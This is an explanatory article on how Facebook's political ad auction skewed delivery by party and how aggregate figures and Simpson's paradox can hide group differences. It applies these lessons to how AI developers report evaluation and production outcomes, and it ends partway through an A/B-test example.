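# Reporting deployed-model outcomes by group: what Facebook's political ad reports suggest for AI developers

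## What an ad report and an AI developer's report contain

Reporting by group means giving a system's results separately for different kinds of people, alongside one overall number. It matters because the overall number can be the same whether or not the system works better for some people than for others. In one well-documented case, researchers who bought political ads on Facebook in 2019 found that Facebook showed the ads mostly to people it predicted would already agree with them. The performance reports Facebook gave advertisers had no breakdown that would show this pattern. The developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude also publish performance figures, and readers have reason to ask whether those figures omit similar differences between groups.

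In both kinds of report, an *aggregate figure* is one number computed over all users, ads or responses together, such as the 100,000 times an ad appeared on people's screens. A *breakdown* gives the same figure separately for each group, such as 60,000 views from women and 40,000 from men. A *subgroup* is a set of users or cases that share a trait, such as women over 65 or people who write in Spanish.

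### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

*Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides the process of running a Facebook ad into two phases, ad creation and ad delivery. In ad creation, the advertiser uploads the text, pictures and link and chooses an audience. The advertiser can specify the audience by traits such as age, location and interests, or upload a list of names, email addresses or phone numbers for Facebook to match against its accounts. In 2019 the traits included Facebook's guess at whether a person was likely to engage with liberal or conservative political content. The advertiser also sets a budget, per day or for the life of the ad, and picks an objective. Under "Reach", Facebook tries to show the ad to as many users as possible. Under "Traffic", it looks for the users most likely to click.

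Ad delivery starts once Facebook has approved the ad, and Facebook then chooses who sees it. It has to choose because the budget is finite, the audience is large and other advertisers want to reach the same people. Ali and colleagues point out in the 2021 conference version of their paper that a platform also has its own reasons not to show users too many ads. So before Facebook shows someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person.

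The highest bid does not always win. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Meta, write in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* that the auction ranks ads by a total value, which combines the bid with the ad's relevance to the user. Relevance is largely a machine-learning prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and the system adds a judgement of the ad's quality based partly on earlier viewers' feedback. In a passage that Ali and colleagues quote, Facebook told advertisers that "more relevant ads often cost less and see more results". Meta now uses several thousand of the latest graphics processors to train the model behind ad recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026).

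In a simplified version of Facebook's auction, an ad's value is the bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, and the ad with the higher value is shown. A progressive candidate bids $2 and a conservative candidate bids $3 to reach the same two voters, Ana and Bill. Facebook predicts a 3% chance that Ana will click on the progressive ad and a 1% chance that she will click on the conservative one. The ads are then worth 6 cents and 3 cents, so Ana sees the progressive ad despite its lower bid. For Bill the predictions are reversed, so the ads are worth 2 cents and 9 cents, and he sees the conservative one. The progressive candidate would have to bid more than $9 a click to reach him. Although both candidates targeted both voters, each reached only the voter who probably agreed with them already. Predicting clicks is enough to produce this result, even if nobody at Facebook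 intended it.

The result is *delivery skew*, a difference in composition between the audience an advertiser targeted and the people who saw the ad. If women are half of the target audience but 70% of the people who see the ad, the skew is 20 percentage points.

Meta measures something close to this for certain ads. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) describes a system that Meta built under a settlement with the US Department of Justice and launched for housing ads in the United States. Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the system measures the viewers' demographic make-up and adjusts delivery so that the audience more closely resembles the people eligible to see the ad.

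Burtch and colleagues measured how common such differences are in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, in which an advertiser runs two or more versions of a campaign. Meta assigns users to the versions at random, but the auction still determines which of the users assigned to each version see an ad. The researchers compared the resulting audiences trait by trait, and in 22% of the comparisons the averages differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. The share was 0.16% in a second kind of test, which compares people eligible to see a campaign with a random group that Meta keeps from seeing it.

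Advertisers often gave the versions different targeting, budgets or placements, so the auction does not account for all of the 22%. The researchers found no imbalance in tests with closely matched settings, though they could find only 20 such tests. They also regard the divergence as intentional and useful, since it lets an advertiser see how a campaign would perform in ordinary use. That is reasonable for someone selling shoes, but a candidate who wants to reach the other side's supporters has a different interest.

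### What Facebook's reports contained in 2019 and contain now

While an ad runs, Facebook gives the advertiser nearly live statistics. Ali and colleagues report that in 2019 the main ones were impressions (how many times the ad appeared), reach (how many different people saw it), clicks and spend. The advertiser could break these down by gender, by age in ten-year brackets and by location, using the 210 US television markets known as Designated Market Areas, but not by political leaning.

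Facebook had already inferred people's political leanings and let advertisers target by them. Oddly, a campaign that targeted liberals and conservatives in one audience still couldn't learn how many of each had seen its ad. To find out, it would have had to buy a separate ad for each group, which is one of the methods the researchers used.

In 2026, Meta's ad reports still have no breakdown by political leaning. *Insights API Breakdowns*, Meta's guide to the software interface through which advertisers retrieve their results, covers age, gender, country, region, device and hour of the day, among others. Meta's technical reference, *Ad Insights*, lists more than eighty possible breakdowns, including product brand and trending video topic, but not political leaning.

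The public can search the Ad Library, a separate database of ads on Meta's platforms. Meta keeps ads about elections, politics and social issues there for seven years, according to its *Ad Library Tools*. Meta's *Archived Ad* describes what each record contains.

| | Advertiser's report, 2019 | Advertiser's report, 2026 | Public Ad Library record, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | Count | Count | Range, such as 10,000 to 50,000 |
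| Reach | Count | Count | Total only for Brazil, the EU and the UK |
| Clicks | Count | Count | Absent |
| Spend | Amount | Amount | Range, such as $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Age and gender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location | US television market | Country, region or US market | Region within a country |
| Political leaning | No | No | No |

Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026) records that Meta replaced the television markets with a different set of regions, Comscore Markets, on 22 June 2026. This affects the researchers' method because location was their main stand-in for party. They targeted Democrats in some markets and Republicans in others, then used the location breakdown to work out the party split. The method should still work in principle with the new boundaries. Since 6 August 2026, some advertisers have also had to switch on the breakdowns by device, by viewer's local hour and by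 how often each person saw an ad.

A larger change came earlier, at the ad creation stage, when Meta (2021) announced that from 19 January 2022 it would remove targeting options that referred to sensitive topics, including political beliefs. Such limits restrict advertisers but leave the auction in place. Ali and colleagues argue that these limits even give the platform more control over who sees an ad, because a broader audience gives the delivery system more people to choose from.

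Meta stopped delivering political ads in the European Union on 6 October 2025, according to its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). The ads continue in the United States, where Meta planned to limit them in the week before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Hutchinson's *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (2026).

Even for age and gender, a reader of the Ad Library cannot calculate delivery skew, because that requires comparing the makeup of the audience the advertiser targeted with that of the people who saw the ad. The library breaks down the people who saw the ad by age and gender, but for the targeted audience it gives only an estimated total size. Approved researchers can get a separate dataset of advertisers' targeting choices, but it doesn't show who was in the resulting audience.

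Meta holds far more data about audiences than it gives advertisers. Burtch and colleagues note that the public interface for A/B tests gives advertisers the age and gender of each audience. For their own study, they compared audiences on 86 features, 72 of which came from the numerical user profiles that Meta uses to rank ads.

### Test scores and real use in AI

Despite its omissions, an ad report is a count of things that happened to real people. The best-known document from an AI developer is the system card, which is usually published when a model is released and mostly reports test results. Most of those results are scores on an *evaluation set*, a fixed collection of prompts that the developer has usually chosen itself. To produce a score, someone runs the model on each prompt, grades the responses against an answer key or with human or AI graders, and calculates the share that pass.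 A model that answers 970 of 1,000 test questions about medicines correctly scores 97%.

*Production traffic* is the stream of real conversations and requests that a released model handles, and a *deployed-model outcome* is what the model did in that traffic. To measure the same skill in production, the developer would have to find the questions about medicines among millions of conversations, draw a sample, and grade the answers without an answer key. Suppose graders judge 940 of 1,000 sampled answers correct, or 94%. This figure and the 97% can both be accurate because they describe different sets of questions.

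A model's failure rate in testing can differ from its rate in production for ordinary reasons. People misspell drug names, leave out their age, upload a blurry photograph of a label or ask their real question in the sixth message. A business may have added its own instructions and documents to the model. Developers also often fill safety tests with prompts designed to make a model fail, and the failure rate on those can be far higher than in daily use. So an evaluation score alone doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the failure rate in production.

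A production rate also depends on its *denominator*, the set of cases it covers. Thirty harmful replies in a million conversations is a rate of 0.003%. If all thirty occurred among the 2,000 conversations in which people mentioned self-harm, the rate for those conversations is 1.5%.

For an AI developer, the counterpart of delivery skew is the *outcome gap*, a difference between groups in how often a system fails or succeeds. If a model gives wrong dosages in 2% of its answers to English speakers and 6% of its answers to Spanish speakers, the outcome gap is 4 percentage points. The Facebook case is mainly about delivery skew, which concerns who receives something. Chatbot users arrive with their own questions, so the concern is usually how well the system works for each group.

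Test scores and production rates also differ in what a "group" can be. An evaluation set has no users, so a developer can only break down its results by traits of the text, such as the prompt's language or topic, or the invented people written into it. In production, groups can consist of real users who differ in age, first language or disability, but the developer may not know any of these traits.

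Access to the evidence also varies. A developer that runs its own chat app can keep the conversations, within the limits of its privacy terms. It often sees less when people use the model through a *deployer*, a business that builds the model into its own product, because the end users are the deployer's customers and contracts may restrict what the developer keeps. If the developer releases the model for anyone to download, it may see no traffic. A deployer can examine the requests and responses in its own product and may know a lot about its customers, but it cannot compare its data with anyone else's.

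Users see only their own conversations. Someone who gets a bad answer about a medicine can't tell whether other people get the same answer or whether the way she writes caused it. The public sees what the developer publishes and what outsiders find by running their own prompts through the released model. Those outside tests are useful, but they also produce scores on an evaluation set. Only someone with access to production traffic can calculate a rate for it.

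## The political skew that Facebook's reports did not show

Facebook did not tell advertisers how many Democrats and how many Republicans had seen an ad, so Ali and colleagues found a way to work it out. The team came from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and Upturn, a non-profit. In 2019 they registered as a political advertiser and spent about $13,700 on ads. They released a preprint that December and a shorter conference paper in March 2021, and some results differ between the two.

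Most of the ads promoted either Bernie Sanders, who was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, or Donald Trump. By early July 2019 each had spent more on Facebook ads than any other major candidate in his party. The researchers copied nearly all their ads from the real campaigns, changing "I" to the candidate's name where necessary.

### Using location to work out party

North Carolina publishes its voter records, which include each voter's party registration. Facebook, for its part, told advertisers how many people had seen an ad in each television market. The researchers put these two facts together, using a method that some of them had already used to measure racial skew in job and housing ads:

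1. They divided North Carolina's television markets into two sets with roughly equal populations. One set included Charlotte and Greensboro, and the other included Raleigh-Durham and Wilmington.
2. They uploaded a list of registered Democrats from the Charlotte set and a list of registered Republicans from the Raleigh set, and aimed the same ad at both. If Facebook reported a viewer in Charlotte, that viewer was a Democrat. A viewer in Raleigh was a Republican.
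3. They compared Facebook's estimates of how many people on each list they could reach in a day, and shortened the longer list until the estimates matched. One audience ended up with 70,000 Democrats and 63,137 Republicans.
4. They built a second audience the other way round, with Republicans from the Charlotte set and Democrats from the Raleigh set.
5. They repeated the procedure with different voters, which made four audiences. They ran each ad to all four and added up the results.

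The swap in step 4 accounts for differences between the regions. If people around Charlotte use Facebook more, an ad shown to the first audience might reach 800 Democrats around Charlotte and 300 Republicans around Raleigh, which looks like 73% Democrats. In the swapped audience, it might reach 400 Republicans around Charlotte and 500 Democrats around Raleigh, or 56% Democrats. The combined total is 1,300 Democrats out of 2,000 people, or 65%. Each party is counted once in the busier region, so the regional difference largely cancels out.

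The method will misclassify some people, such as a Charlotte Democrat who has moved to Raleigh. Such errors tend to pull the result towards 50%, so they are more likely to hide a skew than create one.

### What the party split showed

In both versions of the paper, about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad were Democrats, compared with 39% for the Trump ad. The 99% confidence intervals (the ranges of values compatible with the data) did not overlap. The two ads ran at the same time from the same account, with the same audiences, budget and objective, and differed only in their content and link.

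The preprint also includes a neutral ad that encouraged people to vote, whose audience was 47% Democratic. This is a useful baseline because it shows roughly whom Facebook reached in these audiences when the ad favoured no candidate. The Sanders ad's audience was 22 percentage points more Democratic than this baseline and the Trump ad's was 8 points less, so most of the 30-point gap came from the Sanders ad. Ali and colleagues left the neutral ad out of this comparison in the published version.

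A real campaign with an ordinary list of voters would not have seen this skew, because its report would have shown only how many people the ad reached in Charlotte and in Raleigh, with both parties combined in each number.

As a more direct test, the researchers also bought separate copies of each ad for users Facebook had labelled liberal and for those it had labelled conservative, then compared the totals. According to the preprint, liberals made up more than 60% of the people who saw the Democratic ads and 25% of those who saw the Republican ones.

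Northeastern University's news article about the study, *Facebook has already decided how you’re going to vote*, wrongly presented these figures as the share of liberal users who saw each ad. That share has a different denominator and could be far smaller, since a cheap ad might reach a few hundred people in an audience of thousands.

In nine experiments with Facebook's labels, in places from New York to Florida, the Sanders ad always reached a more liberal audience than the Trump ad. The skew was usually weaker when the audience had more than 10,000 daily users. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that a small audience has too few people of the opposing leaning whom Facebook expects to like the ad. If they are right, ads for county candidates would tend to be skewed more than ads for presidential candidates.

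The researchers found no statistically significant difference in delivery between the ads when they targeted people who had given money to political campaigns. They built these audiences from federal records and, for smaller Democratic donors, a filing by the fundraising platform ActBlue. The result was surprising because donors are about as partisan as voters get, and Facebook might have been expected to sort them even more sharply. The researchers suggest that Facebook may not have known enough about these users to predict their politics, though they call this speculation. They also had only two donor audiences instead of four, and so less data to detect a difference. Either way, the 30-point gap among North Carolina voters doesn't apply to every audience.

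### Ads that looked identical to users

Sanders supporters and Trump supporters react differently to a Sanders ad. If early viewers' clicks and likes affect who sees the ad later, the skew could come from users' reactions rather than from Facebook. To separate these two explanations, the researchers needed ads that Facebook could tell apart but people could not.

The researchers made an ad with an American flag and a call to register to vote, and linked it to a website they controlled. When an advertiser submits an ad, an automated Facebook program reads the linked page. The researchers' server detected requests from Facebook's internet addresses and returned a copy of either the Trump or the Sanders campaign page. It sent everyone else to a government page about registering to vote. The ads therefore appeared to Facebook's system to promote rival candidates, although users saw the same ad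 and landed on the same page.

Delivery still depended on the hidden page. The ad with the Sanders page reached a more liberal audience than the ad with the Trump page. In the published version of the paper, reaching conservatives also cost 1.4 times as much with the Sanders ad as with the Trump ad, and reaching liberals cost 1.4 times as much with the Trump ad as with the Sanders ad. In the preprint, the figures were 1.5 times for conservatives and 1.2 times for liberals. The difference probably comes from the method of calculation. For the published version, the researchers compared the cost of reaching the first 1,000 users. For the preprint, they compared the cost of reaching as many users as the more expensive ad had reached.

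This experiment is the best evidence in the study that Facebook's own classification of an ad can produce a skew before anyone reacts to it. The advertiser had also chosen the "Reach" objective and paid for views, so Facebook earned nothing extra from clicks. The researchers also call Facebook's classification the primary source of the skew, which is harder to establish. The axis on the experiment's published chart is marked from 40% to 50% Democrats, so the gap was clearly smaller than the 30 points between the real ads in North Carolina. Users' reactions and the "Traffic" objective that the researchers chose for the real ads may each have produced some of the difference.

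### The price of reaching the other side

For a week in August 2019, the researchers ran visibly different Sanders and Trump ads to liberal and conservative audiences of more than 30,000 people each in Michigan and Wisconsin. They budgeted $100 a day for each combination of ad and audience, and told Facebook to show each ad to each person at most once, so the system had to keep finding new people.

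On the first day, the Trump ad reached 7,588 people in the conservative audience and the Sanders ad reached 4,772. Facebook charged $10.98 per 1,000 impressions for the Trump ad and $15.39 for the Sanders ad, 40% more. Both versions of the paper include these figures. Users could see whose ad it was, so their reactions may account for part of the difference. In the preprint, Ali and colleagues also report that a neutral ad cost $12.65 per 1,000 impressions in the same audience, so the Trump ad cost about 13% less than the neutral ad and the Sanders ad about 22% more.

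The price of reaching another person rose as each ad reached more of its audience, presumably because Facebook started with the people who were cheapest to reach. According to the preprint, showing the Sanders ad to the first 1,000 conservatives cost about $10. After it had reached 10,000 conservatives, showing it to another 1,000 cost about $37. The corresponding costs for liberals were about $5 and $15. By the end of the week, the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad had reached 17,964, or 18% fewer.

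| Result | Preprint, 2019 | Published version, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats among viewers of the Sanders ad | About 69% | About 69% |
| Democrats among viewers of the Trump ad | About 39% | About 39% |
| Democrats among viewers of the neutral ad | 47% | Not given |
| First-day price to reach conservatives, Sanders against Trump | $15.39 against $10.98 | $15.39 against $10.98 |
| Penalty for identical-looking ads, Sanders page to conservatives | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
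| Penalty for identical-looking ads, Trump page to liberals | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Range of the penalty during the week-long test | 2 to 4 times | 2 to 3.5 times |

A campaign's ad report shows what the campaign pays but not what its opponent pays to reach the same people, so $15.39 might look like the going rate.

The researchers measured only their own ads, for two candidates, from accounts with little history, and they say they cannot draw conclusions about political ads in general. Facebook gave them estimates of audience sizes rather than counts, and they could not see signals such as how long people looked at an ad. But they found similar skews when they used a second account, ran the ads separately so that they did not compete with each other, and varied the budget from $10 to $100. Those budgets are small, but the preprint cites an analysis of Facebook's political ad archive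 in which 82% of ads had cost less than $100.

### Facebook's reply

The Washington Post published *Facebook's ad tools subsidize partisanship, research shows* on 10 December 2019. In a statement to the newspaper, quoted by Northeastern University, Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said it "should not come as a surprise" that ads about a candidate reach people in the candidate's party. "Ads should be relevant to the people who see them," he said, adding that campaigns can always reach the audiences they want with the right targeting, objective and spend.

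He has a point that the skew was unsurprising. Anyone who knew how the auction worked could have guessed its direction, but not its size or how much it cost advertisers.

The argument from relevance works for some ads. A campaign asking for donations wants to reach its supporters, and Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, accepted that the skew might not matter there. The argument works badly for ads meant to change minds, because the people the campaign most wants to reach may be the least likely to click. Laura Edelson, a New York University researcher not involved in the study, questioned the use of the word "relevant". In a passage from the Post's article that appears in NYU Tandon's *Facebook’s ad tools subsidize partisanship, research shows*, she argued that ads from both sides are equally relevant to someone who has to vote, even if the voter likes one side more. Facebook's predictions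 are closer to a measure of which side the voter likes. Still, wider delivery isn't automatically better for voters, and the preprint cites research by Bail and others in which exposure to opposing politicians' messages seemed to make people more partisan.

Osborne's last claim is also partly true, since the Sanders ad did reach nearly 18,000 conservatives. But a campaign can only correct its targeting or raise its spending if it knows whom it is missing, and Facebook's report did not include that. Even if relevance is a good reason to show an ad to more Democrats than Republicans, the report should still include the resulting split. A fundraiser would be glad to learn that 69% of viewers were Democrats, while a campaign trying to win over Republicans would change its plans.

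Privacy would be a better defence, because political leaning is sensitive and detailed counts can expose individuals. Facebook had already stopped telling advertisers how many of their uploaded records matched real accounts, after researchers showed that these numbers leaked personal information. This risk is a good reason not to report the politics of an ad's 12 viewers in a small town, but a weak reason to withhold a rounded percentage for an ad with 10,000 viewers, especially when any advertiser in 2019 could get a similar figure by buying two ads instead of one.

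A month after the study came out, Facebook decided not to limit how campaigns could target political ads. Google had limited targeting in November 2019 and Twitter had banned political ads altogether, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook again declines to limit political ad targeting* (2020). Facebook's *Expanded Transparency and More Controls for Political Ads* (2020) defended the company's policy by arguing that voters "should be able to hear from those who wish to lead them". That argument fits poorly with an ad auction that charged more to show Sanders ads to conservatives.

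Facebook also argued that private companies should not make such decisions and called for regulation. Regulating delivery itself would be difficult in the United States. Broadcasters must offer rival candidates air time on equivalent terms, but Ali and colleagues expect the constitutional protection of free speech to block a similar rule for online platforms. They think requirements to disclose who is speaking to whom have the strongest legal basis. A breakdown of viewers by party would be a disclosure of that kind.

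### Real campaign ads in Germany

Ali and colleagues could measure only their own ads. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) studied ads that real parties bought for the German federal election of September 2021. They collected 81,549 ads from the six main parties and their candidates, which cost about €9.8 million and appeared on screens more than 1.1 billion times. For each ad they combined the public Ad Library record with Meta's restricted data on the advertiser's targeting choices.

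They could then compare the audience each party targeted with the one it reached, but only by age and gender. Every party except the Greens reached fewer women than it had targeted. The far-right AfD reached 12.91% more men than targeted, while the Greens reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men. The AfD's viewers were generally older than its targets, and every other party's were younger. The typical age difference ranged from 4.6 years for the Social Democrats to 6.4 for the Greens.

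These shifts run in the same direction as the parties' support. The Greens do better among women and the AfD among men, as one would expect if Facebook showed ads to people it predicted would agree with them. But the comparison is less controlled than the one in North Carolina, because about 72% of the ads also used criteria other than age, gender and location. If a party targets both sexes but picks an interest that is more common among men, its viewers will be mostly male even if Facebook delivers the ad evenly. The study therefore can't show how much of each gap came from the auction.

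The researchers also found large differences between parties in how often ads appeared per euro spent. The average ad appeared 126.71 times per euro, compared with 36.18 for the Greens, 181.53 for the pro-market Free Democrats and 203.49 for the AfD. The researchers regard this as a possible sign that the system favours populists, but they also give an innocent explanation, which is that Green voters have above-average incomes and may cost more to reach.

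The researchers looked for a party advantage beyond the known factors by training a statistical model to predict each ad's views per euro from its targeting, audience and content. The Free Democrats' ads got about 13 more views per euro than predicted, and the AfD's about 3 more. This is weak evidence for an advantage to populists, since the party with the larger surplus isn't populist. The model's inputs also included each ad's party, so its predictions may already have included much of any advantage.

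The model explained only 40% of the variation between ads, which Bär and colleagues take as a sign that outsiders lack important information. Their figures for spending and impressions were also rough, because the library gives ranges and they had to use the midpoints.

### How campaigns aimed their own ads in 2020

If a campaign mostly wants to reach its own supporters, the auction helps it. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that this was common before the 2020 US presidential election. Academics and Meta employees carried out the study together, and the academics controlled the analysis and the text. The researchers used Meta's internal records of which ads appeared in each participant's feed, and asked participants which party they supported. Combining these two sources, neither of which is available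 to advertisers, produced the breakdown by party that ad reports lack.

Democrats saw mainly Democratic presidential ads and Republicans saw mainly Republican ones. Most of these ads were "list-targeted", meaning the campaign had supplied data about the people it wanted to reach. The share was 73% under a broad definition of a presidential ad and 90% under a narrow one. Allcott and colleagues conclude that campaigns may have deliberately targeted their own side. Of the presidential ads that participants saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade, which fits this explanation. Among the ads that reached the other party's supporters, persuasion was the most common aim.

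So the partisan pattern in people's feeds cannot be attributed to Facebook's auction alone or to the campaigns alone. The auction chose which people on a campaign's list saw the ad, and the study does not separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the campaign's targeting. "List-targeted" also covers lookalike audiences, in which the campaign supplies a list and Facebook finds other people who resemble those on it. Ads targeted at lookalike audiences made up about 20% of all the political ads that participants saw on Facebook.

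The same researchers removed political ads from some participants' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign, and detected no effect on polarisation, political knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and was precise enough to rule out all but small effects on most of these outcomes. This makes it hard to argue that skewed delivery in those weeks changed the election result or made the parties' supporters more polarised. However, the experiment compared the usual ads with no ads, so it didn't test what would happen if the ads reached both sides equally. Ads may also matter more early in a campaign or in a less prominent race. Whatever the effect on voters, a campaign that paid for a mixed audience and got a one-sided one was still mistaken about what it had bought.

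### What changed after 2019

In January 2022, Meta removed the political targeting options that had given advertisers the most direct way to aim an ad by political leaning. In *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied what advertisers did instead. They collected the targeting choices of 22,479 accounts that ran political ads in the month before the 2022 midterm elections, and looked for interests that are not political by name but are more common in one party.

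To measure this, they uploaded lists of registered Democrats and Republicans from seven southern states. They then asked Facebook's planning tool how many people on each list had a given interest. The tool put 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats down as interested in Ted Nugent, a rock musician and outspoken conservative. The researchers' score for an interest is the difference between the two percentages divided by their sum:

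(12.3 − 5.2) ÷ (12.3 + 5.2) ≈ 0.40

A score of 0 means the interest is equally common in both parties, and a score of 1 means only Republicans have it. At 0.40, an audience of Nugent fans drawn from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would be about 70% Republican.

Advertisers spent about $3 million on ads that excluded people interested in Nugent, and $3.7 million on ads that excluded fans of Kid Rock, another musician who supports the Republicans. Of the interests that Republican-leaning accounts used to include people, 46.7% leaned Republican and 9.6% Democratic. Democratic-leaning accounts also favoured interests from their own side, though less strongly. But these substitutes are crude, because excluding Nugent fans removes only about one Republican in eight, and the interests on which advertisers spent the most, such as "Politics" and "Community issues", hardly leaned towards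 either party.

The removal also made ad delivery harder to check, since people can no longer buy separate ads for the users Facebook considers liberal and those it considers conservative. They can still upload voter lists and swap locations, but this requires public voter records with party registration, which many countries don't have.

Repp (2026), in *The Strategic Use of Microtargeting*, studied the 2025 German federal election using expert interviews, social media posts and spending data, and concluded that narrow political targeting had not disappeared under stricter European rules. These sources show how parties plan and pay for their ads, but not who sees them. The 2025 study of Meta's A/B tests by Burtch and colleagues measured delivery, but for advertisers in general rather than by party. Meta stopped delivering political ads in the European Union in October 2025, so researchers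 can't repeat the German comparison for any later election there.

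## How a total can hide or reverse what happens to a group

Facebook's reports on the Sanders and Trump ads gave accurate totals, but nobody could use them to work out how many viewers were Democrats. Any figure computed over everyone has this limitation, because it combines each group's size with what happened to its members.

The overall rate is a weighted average. To calculate it, multiply each group's share of all cases by that group's rate, then add the results:

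overall rate = (share of group 1 × rate of group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate of group 2) + …

The shares add up to 100%, and together they make up the *group mix*.

Delivery skew is a problem with each group's share of the people reached, and an outcome gap is a difference in outcome rates between groups. Either can occur without the other. An ad can reach equal numbers of men and women but get twice as many clicks from men, and a chatbot whose users are 90% English speakers can answer equally well in every language.

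### A small group inside a good average

Suppose an AI model fails in 1% of cases for 95% of its users and in 12% of cases for the other 5%. If everyone uses it equally often, the overall failure rate is:

(95% × 1%) + (5% × 12%) = 0.95% + 0.60% = 1.55%

The smaller group makes up 5% of users but has 39% of the failures. A reader who sees only the 1.55% total can't tell this model from one that fails 1.55% of the time for everybody. Changes in the smaller group are also hard to notice from the total. If that group's failure rate doubled to 24%, the total would rise only to 2.15%, about as much as if the majority's rate had risen from 1% to 1.6% instead.

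A low total does limit how often the model can fail a large group, but it puts little or no limit on failures for a small one. Dividing the 1.55% total by the group's 5% share gives a maximum failure rate of 31%, because at any higher rate the group's failures alone would exceed the total. For a group that makes up half of all users, the maximum is 3.1%. For a group that makes up 1%, the total sets no limit, because the model could fail these users every time and still have an overall failure rate of 1.55%.

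### When every group does worse and the total improves

Comparing two totals is riskier than reading one because the mix of groups can change between them. In the next example, a developer replaces one version of a model with another and counts the failures in 10,000 conversations with each.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, conversations | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Group A, failures | 100 (2%) | 270 (3%) |
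| Group B, conversations | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Group B, failures | 500 (10%) | 120 (12%) |
| Everyone, failures | 600 (6%) | 390 (3.9%) |

The new version fails more often for both groups, yet the overall failure rate fell by about a third because group A, which has a much lower failure rate under either version, grew from half of the conversations to nine-tenths. That shift alone would have cut the overall rate to 2.8%, but the higher failure rates within the groups added 1.1 points.

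This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which dividing a population into groups makes a relationship appear, disappear or reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson and George Yule described the effect around 1900, but it was named after a paper Simpson published in 1951. In Simpson's numbers, half of the patients recovered whether or not they were treated, so the treatment looked useless. But 8 of 13 treated men recovered, compared with 4 of 7 untreated men, and 12 of 27 treated women recovered, compared with 2 of 5 untreated women. The treated patients did better within each sex but not overall, because women recovered less often, treated or not, and most of the treated patients were women.

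Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the death rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China, even though it was higher in China within every age group. A larger share of Italy's cases were among older people, who were more likely to die of the disease.

A full reversal can happen only if the groups have different rates and the mix of groups differs between the two things compared. The ranges of group rates must also overlap. If the new version's group failure rates had been 11% and 12%, its total rate would have exceeded the old version's under any mix, since a total always lies between the lowest and highest group rates. In simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversals occurred in no more than about 3% of cases. But those simulations used randomly generated numbers, and a change in mix can badly distort a comparison without reversing it.

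The mix of people who use an AI product can change quickly. Among ChatGPT users whose names OpenAI could classify as masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate that as many as 80% of users were male in the first weeks after release. A name is only a proxy for gender, but a change this large is probably real. By May 2025, ChatGPT use was also growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

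A total from 2024 and one from 2025 therefore describe different populations, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT works better for men or for people in rich countries. With two groups, a change in the mix moves the total by the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' rates. If one group failed 8 percentage points more often than the other, a 15-point change in the mix would move the total by 1.2 points with no change in the model. A product's overall failure rate can also rise while the product improves for everyone, if it spreads from early adopters to people it serves less well. This would happen if the two versions in the table had come out in the opposite order.

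### Why the mix changed

A developer can rule out a full reversal by running both versions at the same time and assigning conversations to them at random, so that both get roughly the same mix of groups. In the example above, if each group had supplied half of each version's conversations, the total would have risen from 6% to 7.5%, and the developer would have seen that the new version was worse.

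Even with random assignment, the total can improve while one group does worse. Suppose a new version of the model with the 1.55% failure rate cuts the majority's rate from 1% to 0.8% but raises the small group's from 12% to 14%. If the mix of groups stays the same, the total still falls to 1.46%.

Something like this may have happened in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which tested whether training a language model to be fairer about one trait makes it less fair about others. The overall results showed no such side effect, but the results for each context showed that the models had become significantly worse in ambiguous contexts involving physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper attributes the difference to Simpson's paradox. But if the researchers used the same questions before and after training, the mix of questions didn't change, so a true reversal was impossible.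 Stable or better results elsewhere probably hid the losses instead.

If the mix did change, the correct interpretation depends on why it changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group also makes it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the mix. Suppose an advertising campaign happened to bring in thousands of Group A users just as the new version came out. The version didn't cause the change in mix, so the group rates correctly show that the version is worse.

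The new version may instead have failed Group B so often that most of them left. In that case, the version itself caused the change in mix, and 3.9% is an accurate failure rate for the people who stayed, but it would be wrong to call this an improvement. The table fits both explanations equally well, so a developer has to find out separately why people came or went.

### Ad tests that compare different audiences

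A/B tests of ads on Meta and Google can go wrong in the same way. The platform assigns users to the two ads at random, but its delivery system then picks different kinds of people to see each one. Researchers call this *divergent delivery*. It is a difference between the two ads' viewers, whereas delivery skew is a difference between one ad's viewers and its target audience.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, show how this can produce the wrong winner. In their example, an advertiser tests an ad called Words against an ad called Numbers. The platform can distinguish two types of users, Poets and Quants, but the advertiser can't. Each ad is measured by its *lift*, the additional responses it causes, which we can treat here as extra sign-ups per 1,000 viewers.

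| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants as a share of viewers | 42% | 74% |
| Lift in the advertiser's report | 20 | 24 |

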